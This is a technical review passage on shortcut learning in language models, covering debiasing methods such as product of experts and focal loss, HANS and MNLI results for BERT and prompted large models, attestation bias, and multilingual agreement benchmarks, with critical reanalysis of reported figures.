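A language model can learn short-range word statistics from any text, so choosing different sentences will not remove them. Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, penalized these statistics directly. They fitted a trigram model to the training text and used it to generate sentences that are plausible three words at a time but often make no sense as a whole. They then trained LSTMs to give high probabilities to the real words and low ones to the generated words:

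loss = −sum over real words of ln *P*(word) − α × sum over generated words of ln(1 − *P*(word)).

α controls the strength of the penalty. A generated word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69α to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01α.

On the 2016 agreement test, the penalty reduced the LSTM's errors by up to 46% on the hardest cases. This supports the idea that short-range statistics compete with the subject rule, since the penalty contains no information about subjects. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also make a model worse at straightforward sentences, because trigram text contains many good phrases.

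They also found that increasing an ordinary LSTM's size or training data improves its predictions of trigram text, which they interpret as a growing reliance on *n*-grams. Another explanation is that trigram text shares its words and short phrases with real English, so a better model of English should also predict trigram text better.

### Product of experts

Other methods leave the training data alone and change how much each example contributes. In a product of experts, a deliberately weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model trains in combination with it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, give the formula. For each label, the method adds the two models' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

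combined probabilities = softmax(log *p*(weak) + log *p*(main)).

Training minimizes the loss of the combined prediction. Afterwards, researchers discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model starts at 50% for each. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined probability is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

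The error signal is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. For an example that fits the shortcut, that probability is 0.95, so the signal is 0.05. On a counterexample, the weak model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, so the signal is 0.95. In ordinary training, both signals start at 0.5. The next table adds up the signals for 100 examples, five of them counterexamples.

| | Ordinary training, each | Ordinary training, total | Product of experts, each | Product of experts, total |
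|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary examples | 0.50 | 47.5 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| 5 counterexamples | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

The two totals are now equal, so in the two-weight model of gradient descent described earlier, they cancel out for the easy feature and add up for the hard one. The main model gets the counterexamples right after one step instead of about 600.

The cancellation ends as the hard feature gains weight. The total error on ordinary examples shrinks faster than the total error on counterexamples, and the easy feature's weight becomes negative. The main model uses the shortcut in reverse to offset the weak model. This causes no mistakes in the two-weight model, where the hard feature is always reliable, but it could reduce a real network's accuracy on ordinary examples once the weak model is removed.

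A related method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the weak model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 1, the multipliers here are 0.05 for an ordinary example and 0.95 for a counterexample, the same ratio as above. With γ = 2, they are 0.0025 and 0.90, so a counterexample counts 361 times as much as an ordinary example.

### Weak models from short training

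Researchers can make a weak model by giving it only a few chosen features, such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, but then they have to know the shortcut in advance. They don't need to know it if the model learns shortcuts first, because a copy trained only briefly should then have learned little else and can serve as the weak model. This approach is called self-debiasing because the weak model is an undertrained version of the main one.

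In the two-weight model, stopping after ten steps gives a weak model that assigns the correct label a probability of 88% on ordinary examples and 14% on counterexamples. In 100 examples, the initial error signals would total 11.4 for ordinary examples and 4.3 for counterexamples. If training stopped after 60 steps instead, the totals would be almost equal. A large weak model trained for too long may also memorize the counterexamples, and it would then no longer distinguish them from ordinary examples.

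Utama and colleagues create a weak model by limiting its training data rather than its training time. They train a BERT-sized model on a small part of the training set, such as 2,000 MNLI pairs. Other researchers use TinyBERT, a much smaller network that can learn little beyond simple patterns.

Mendelson and Belinkov report that some combinations of training method and weak model did not converge, notably product of experts with a weak model trained on a subset of the data. They suspect that results depend heavily on the choice of weak model. These weak models also cannot distinguish a counterexample from an ordinary pair with a wrong label. They give the recorded label a low probability in both cases, so the main model puts more weight on labelling mistakes too.

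### Results on HANS

The following table compares ordinary fine-tuning with product of experts in three studies of BERT trained on MNLI. It shows percentage accuracy on the counterexamples to each heuristic.

| Study and weak model | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, product of experts | Subsequence, ordinary | Subsequence, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 result listed by Min and colleagues | 28 | 62 | 5 | 19 |
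| Mendelson and Belinkov, chosen features | 38.9 | 65.3 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| Mendelson and Belinkov, TinyBERT trained first | 38.9 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Mendelson and Belinkov, TinyBERT trained jointly | 38.9 | 73.1 | 6.5 | 27.2 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, patterns found automatically | 9.5 | 54.3 | 1.4 | 15.3 |

All three studies found a large improvement on lexical overlap and a much smaller one on subsequences. Reweighting would be expected to produce this difference, because it cannot add to MNLI's few counterexamples to the subsequence heuristic. TinyBERT worked about as well as hand-chosen features, or better, so researchers may not need to specify the shortcut.

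### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava also try to avoid specifying shortcuts, but their method lets people read what the weak model uses. They show GPT-4o batches of MNLI pairs without labels and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns yes or no. They then use statistical tests to narrow 625 candidates to ten that are associated with a label and remain so on held-out data. Three of the ten measure word overlap, and six involve negation or absolute words such as "never" and "always".

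A pattern in the data may not affect the trained model. To test each pattern, GPT-4o rewrites some pairs to remove it while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the researchers count the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses. BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap patterns had the largest effects, reducing the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

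These effects may be overestimates, since an edit often removes several patterns at once and can change other things in the sentence. In a human check of 50 edited NLI pairs, 45 clearly kept their original label. The method finds only patterns that a program can detect in the text. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known shortcuts in MNLI, so finding them is weak evidence that it could find unknown ones in a new dataset.

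Training BERT with a product of experts that used the verified patterns raised its overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%. A variant that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label reached 65.0%. RoBERTa had less room to improve and rose from 74.5% to 78.0% with the standard version.

### How reliable the gains are

The scores on lexical-overlap counterexamples, 9.5% for ordinary training and 54.3% for product of experts, are averages of only three runs each, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 18.9 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% range for the true difference is about 6 to 84 points. The method very likely helps, but three runs are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely.

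Baselines also vary between studies. Ravuru and Srivastava's baseline of 9.5% is well below the 28% average of the 100 BERT copies and the 38.9% in Mendelson and Belinkov's study. They used batches of 1,024 pairs, so five passes through MNLI gave only about 1,900 weight updates. Their baseline may have had less opportunity to learn from the counterexamples, which would make the improvement look larger.

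Some methods help one model and harm another. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.2% for BERT but fell from 74.5% to 72.5% for RoBERTa.

### Accuracy where the shortcut works

Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT models trained with product of experts scored within 1.2 points of ordinarily trained ones on MNLI. If the two halves of HANS count equally, the paper's averages imply that BERT's accuracy on the entailed half fell from about 99% to 95% with product of experts, and to 85% with extra weight on errors. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy on that half stayed above 97% for every method but one.

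Stronger corrections reduce accuracy more on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Among the 2019 methods that Min and colleagues list, product of experts kept 94% accuracy on entailed lexical-overlap pairs and reached 62% on the counterexamples. A related method, Learned-Mixin+H, reached 77% on the counterexamples but only 68% on the entailed pairs. Its overall HANS score was 69%, compared with 67% for product of experts.

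### The shortcut inside a debiased model

A model can stop following a shortcut and still represent it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with a linear classifier that predicts, from BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair, whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs have this property, so encoding each answer without the representation takes 1 bit. They divide the number of bits needed without the representation by the number needed with the classifier. The latter is the description length, which Lovering and colleagues also used to measure extractability. A higher ratio, called compression, means that the feature is easier to read from the representation.

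| BERT on MNLI | Compression | Bits per pair | Accuracy on lexical-overlap counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 0.71 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 0.53 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 0.31 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, chosen features | 4.0 | 0.25 | 65.3% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.2 | 0.24 | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 0.20 | 74.0% |

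Fine-tuning made word overlap easier to read from the model's representations, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. Strengthening the correction by increasing γ in the focal loss also made overlap easier to read. The exceptions were two methods on SNLI, which improved HANS accuracy but left overlap slightly harder to read than ordinary fine-tuning did. Improvement in accuracy correlated positively with how easily the shortcut could be read in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covered only six to eight kinds of model.

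In the two-weight model, the main model has to detect when the weak model's shortcut applies in order to offset it, which may be one reason for this result. The information may also be useful in itself, and Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier access to the feature is not necessarily bad. Their classifier shows that the information is present, but not that BERT uses it to choose "entailment".

Erasing shortcut information can do more harm than leaving it in place. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with LEACE, which removes chosen features from a model's representations so that a linear classifier can no longer read them. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on the entailed half of HANS fell to 72%.

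## Large language models on the same tests

A large language model can attempt NLI without fine-tuning, from a prompt that contains only instructions, the premise and the hypothesis. In chain-of-thought prompting, researchers also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model fine-tuned on MNLI learns the task from that dataset's labels, while a prompted model relies on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, so their scores may not be directly comparable.

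The latest HANS results for large language models seem to date from 2025. No scores appear to be public for the reasoning models of 2026, which are trained to work through long chains of steps. The available figures therefore describe older models.

### Llama 2 fine-tuned on MNLI

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning examples written by another model. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether such data strengthens the overlap heuristic. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) on different amounts of MNLI, from none to all 391,722 available pairs. A second copy, also fine-tuned on MNLI, wrote the synthetic examples, producing a premise and hypothesis to fit a given label. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, is the accuracy of the lexical-overlap heuristic.

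| | Pairs | All hypothesis words in the premise | Share of those that are entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 391,722 | 0.6% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic | 1,819,813 | 1.5% | 91.7% |

Complete overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic pairs, but the heuristic is only slightly more reliable there.

The researchers then trained each classifier further on up to 73,080 pairs, either synthetic or from MNLI. They expected syntheticData to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. Only the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs clearly showed both effects. The fully trained classifier also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, HANS accuracy was higher after further training on MNLI pairs than after further training on synthetic pairs.

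Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased synthetic set, in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on it reduced accuracy on the lexical-overlap counterexamples towards zero. In the ordinary synthetic data, about 8% of the fully overlapping pairs were counterexamples, which may be why training on it reduced accuracy much less. Zhang and Pavlick present the HANS scores only as curves.

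### Meaning graphs

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tried to weaken the heuristics by adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input. The graph of "The judge advised the scientist" has a node for the advising, with one link to the adviser and another to the person advised. Swapping the nouns swaps the links, so the graph explicitly shows who advised whom, which the overlap heuristic ignores.

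They first fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, with ten runs for each kind of input. They report overall HANS accuracy and how often the models answered "entailment", which is enough to recover the accuracy on each half. Since half of the HANS pairs are entailed,

accuracy on counterexamples = overall accuracy + 50% − share of "entailment" answers.

The last two columns come from this calculation and are approximate. All figures are in per cent.

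| Input to BERT | MNLI | HANS | Answered "entailment" | Entailed pairs right | Counterexamples right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84 | 52 | 94.7 | 97 | 7 |
| Graphs written as text | 74 | 51 | 98.3 | 99 | 3 |
| Sentences and graphs as text | 83 | 47 | 13.4 | 10 | 84 |
| Sentences and graphs through a graph network | 84 | 49 | 13.1 | 12 | 86 |

According to an appendix to the paper, the graph-only models predict "non-entailment" for about 98% of HANS. This must be an error, because the main text and a table of predictions both give "entailment".

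The models with both inputs get about 85% of the counterexamples right, but they do slightly worse than chance overall because they reject nearly every inference. Min, Yang and Wein suggest that the graph-only models may have learned a new overlap heuristic based on names that appear in both graphs.

### GPT-4o without examples

The same researchers prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. The prompt merges "neutral" and "contradiction", so the MNLI score is not directly comparable with three-label scores. Adding five examples to the prompt left the HANS score at 82%.

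GPT-4o scored 82% overall, but its accuracy on the counterexamples alone was not reported. Because half the pairs are counterexamples, that accuracy must be at least 64%, even if GPT-4o got every entailed pair right. This is far above the 2019 BERT's average of about 12%.

With meaning graphs in the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose five points to 87%, while its MNLI score fell to 75%. Min, Yang and Wein attribute both changes to the graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences, which makes the model tend to say "no". GPT-4o did give more "no" answers, 1,759 more on HANS and 2,274 more on MNLI. But the explanation fits the MNLI loss better than the HANS gain, because the extra "no" answers on HANS were mostly right. They amount to 5.9% of the 30,000 pairs, so a five-point gain means that accuracy rose by about 11 points on counterexamples and fell by about one point on entailed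 pairs.

### Reasoning step by step

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, compared chat models' direct answers with their chain-of-thought answers on pairs from MNLI and from each of the three parts of HANS. Both prompts offered the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, and neither contained worked examples. The table averages the results over the three heuristics, in per cent.

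| Model | Direct: entailed | Direct: counterexamples | Direct: all | Steps: entailed | Steps: counterexamples | Steps: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 | 85 | 90 | 96 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 | 65 | 74 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 | 49 | 71 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 59 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 | 61 | 63 | 73 | 57 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 82 | 68 | 77 | 72 | 75 |
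| Llama 2 70B | 69 | 43 | 56 | 72 | 47 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98 | 16 | 57 | 55 | 58 | 57 |

Overall, GPT-4 did better than the crowdworkers in the original HANS study but worse than the linguists.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their figures give this mixed support. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 16% to 58%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about as much, leaving the overall score at 57%. The prompt changed how often the model answered "entailment" without making it better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Llama 3 8B also gained on the counterexamples, but its overall score fell. Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B improved overall, by four and seven points respectively.

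Averages over the three heuristics also hide large differences. The next table gives accuracy on the counterexamples to each one.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, steps | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, direct | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-Pro, steps | 94.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
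| Llama 3 70B, steps | 99.1 | 58.2 | 71.6 |

These three models nearly always reject a hypothesis that only rearranges the premise's words. BERT also improved most on this type of counterexample with longer training. The three models are much less reliable when the hypothesis is a continuous string of words from the premise.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the subsequence counterexamples by 12 points. The paper reports 3,000 pairs for each heuristic, but all of GPT-4's chain-of-thought scores on HANS match whole numbers out of 150, which suggests a smaller sample. If both runs used about 150 subsequence counterexamples, the difference has a standard error of about five points.

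The written reasoning shows how a model can still use a shortcut when given this kind of prompt. Gemini-Pro's analysis treats "the professor recommended the bankers" as a restatement of the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers". In another example, the steps go from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" to the claim that the judge knew the lawyer. The error occurs when the model reads the sentence, and the later steps only repeat it.

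### Examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt can make a model rely more on the heuristic. In separate tests, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three labelled examples, either random MNLI pairs or pairs from the same kind of shortcut data as the test questions. The table shows averages over the three heuristics.

| GPT-3.5 prompt | Entailed | Counterexamples | All HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65% | 61% | 63% |
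| Three MNLI examples | 94% | 24% | 59% |
| Three examples from the shortcut data | 83% | 61% | 72% |

MNLI accuracy rose from 56.7% without examples to 61.7% with either set, so a test on MNLI alone would have shown no difference between the two sets. Yuan and colleagues write that even the examples from the shortcut data did worse than no examples, but those examples raised the overall HANS score by nine points.

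They also report that larger models use shortcuts more. With three MNLI examples, Llama 2's accuracy on the counterexamples was 56% at 7 billion parameters, 24% at 13 billion and 3% at 70 billion. However, the smallest model got only 40% of MNLI pairs right, so its 56% may come from answers that have little to do with the sentences. Without examples, the largest model did best on the counterexamples.

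### Hypotheses that match known facts

A large model can also ignore the premise because its training text already supports the hypothesis. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B four worked examples in the prompt, then tested them on short pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

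To separate inference from memory, they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, for example "George Bush resided in Texas". They kept the hypothesis the same, so it rarely followed from the new premise, though a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were still entailed by accident. They also asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without showing it the premise. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had called true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its percentages only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

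Names seem to trigger the memory. McKenna and colleagues replaced the people, places and things in the original pairs with random common ones of the same type, which did not affect whether the inferences were valid. GPT-3.5 then recognized 55.3% of the entailed pairs, down from 92.3%.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this bias to the success of hypothesis-only classifiers, but notes that it comes from pretraining, not the NLI dataset. HANS cannot detect it, because a model can't have learned from its training text whether a sentence about an unnamed person, such as "the lawyer danced", is true. A model could therefore score 100% on HANS and still accept a familiar fact as entailed when the premise does not support it.

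### Word overlap outside HANS

Yuan and colleagues prompted the models without examples on ordinary Quora question pairs and on PAWS, the paraphrase test with swapped words. Accuracy was lower on PAWS, falling from 73.7% to 64.2% for GPT-4 and from 75.9% to 47.4% for Gemini-Pro, and the models labeled more pairs as duplicates. Both models had rejected almost all the lexical-overlap counterexamples in HANS, so their success on those templates did not carry over fully to longer sentences. Part of the drop may be due to harder sentences.

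Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, argue that overlap also affects how well models handle figurative language. They tested seven models on five NLI datasets with metaphors, then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, which usually made the premise and hypothesis less alike. The table gives results for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a chain-of-thought prompt that included examples. Edit distance is the number of letters to change, add or remove to turn one sentence into the other, so a low distance means high overlap.

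| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Edit distance | Accuracy, literal version | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 6 | 88.6% | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 12 | 87.6% | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 24 | 86.7% | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 27 | 80.6% | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 101 | 88.6% | 108 |

Accuracy fell in every dataset as the sentences became less alike, but some of the rewrites changed the correct label. For example, one replaced "She was Channel's muse" with a statement that she worked as a model, which doesn't imply that she was a muse.

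The lexical-overlap heuristic also does not predict high accuracy on similar sentences. IMPLI keeps the overlap as high as possible in pairs that are not entailed, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever the words matched would do badly on them. Qwen2.5-72B got 95% of IMPLI right. A more likely explanation is that two sentences are easier to compare when only a word or two differs, as Rajaee and colleagues found for BERT. Testing for the heuristic itself would require accuracy for each label at each level of overlap.

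### HANS in the training data

HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences and labels may be in the training data of any later model. This could greatly raise a model's score, since Tu and colleagues' models reached 100% on HANS after training on part of it. Instruction training may also include MNLI or similar datasets, so a prompted model could have learned MNLI's shortcuts even if nobody fine-tuned it on MNLI for the test.

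Memorization does not explain GPT-4's scores well. HANS contains the pairs for all three heuristics, yet GPT-4 got every lexical-overlap counterexample right and about a quarter of the subsequence ones wrong when it answered directly. A model that had memorized the labels should do about equally well on both. GPT-4 could still have learned some constructions from similar sentences elsewhere. Putting new words in the HANS templates would reveal only memorized sentences, so a test for memorized patterns would need constructions that HANS does not contain.

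### Agreement in larger models

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends minimal-pair tests of agreement to many languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark fairly simple because Goldfish models, with only 125 million parameters, average 95.8% across European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark for words like "ever" that need a negative context, lists MultiBLiMP scores for several larger models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

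| Language | Goldfish | Llama 8B | EuroLLM 9B | Gemma 27B | OLMo 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 98.4 | 85.3 | 67.8 | 96.0 | 79.7 | 91.0 |
| Armenian | 98.4 | 96.5 | 72.7 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 98.4 |
| Greek | 98.8 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| Slovak | 95.2 | 85.5 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| Urdu | 96.4 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 |

Larger models do not always do better on these tests. In Icelandic, the Goldfish model beats Llama 3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters, by seven points. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* lists Goldfish as the significantly best model in 14 languages, including Welsh and Catalan, and Llama 3 70B in seven, mostly historical languages such as Latin and Sanskrit. The amount of training text in each language probably explains much of this difference.

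These averages do not separate sentences with attractors from the rest. In English, the noun-only baselines of 2016 did about as well as the Goldfish average, even though they had little evidence of which noun was the subject. Other languages may differ. MultiBLiMP scores therefore cannot replace the kind of test that Yao and colleagues gave Pythia-1B.

The newest commercial models are difficult to test this way because minimal-pair scoring needs the probability of each sentence or verb form, which the provider may not release. McKenna and colleagues could not get these probabilities for GPT-4, so they scored its written answers. Researchers can also ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, but this tests its explicit judgment instead of its prediction of the next word.

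The prompt can also affect results on agreement. In earlier work on nested sentences, Lampinen found that including a few example sentences in the prompt changed how language models compared with people. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, suggest why examples could have this effect. They treat any use of earlier text to improve later predictions as a form of in-context learning, from matching a pronoun to its noun to picking up a task from labelled examples. On this view, a model that sees an isolated nested sentence has less context than a person who has read the instructions for an experiment. However, the examples would have to vary the position of the subject, or a model could pass by copying a pattern such as "agree with the first noun".
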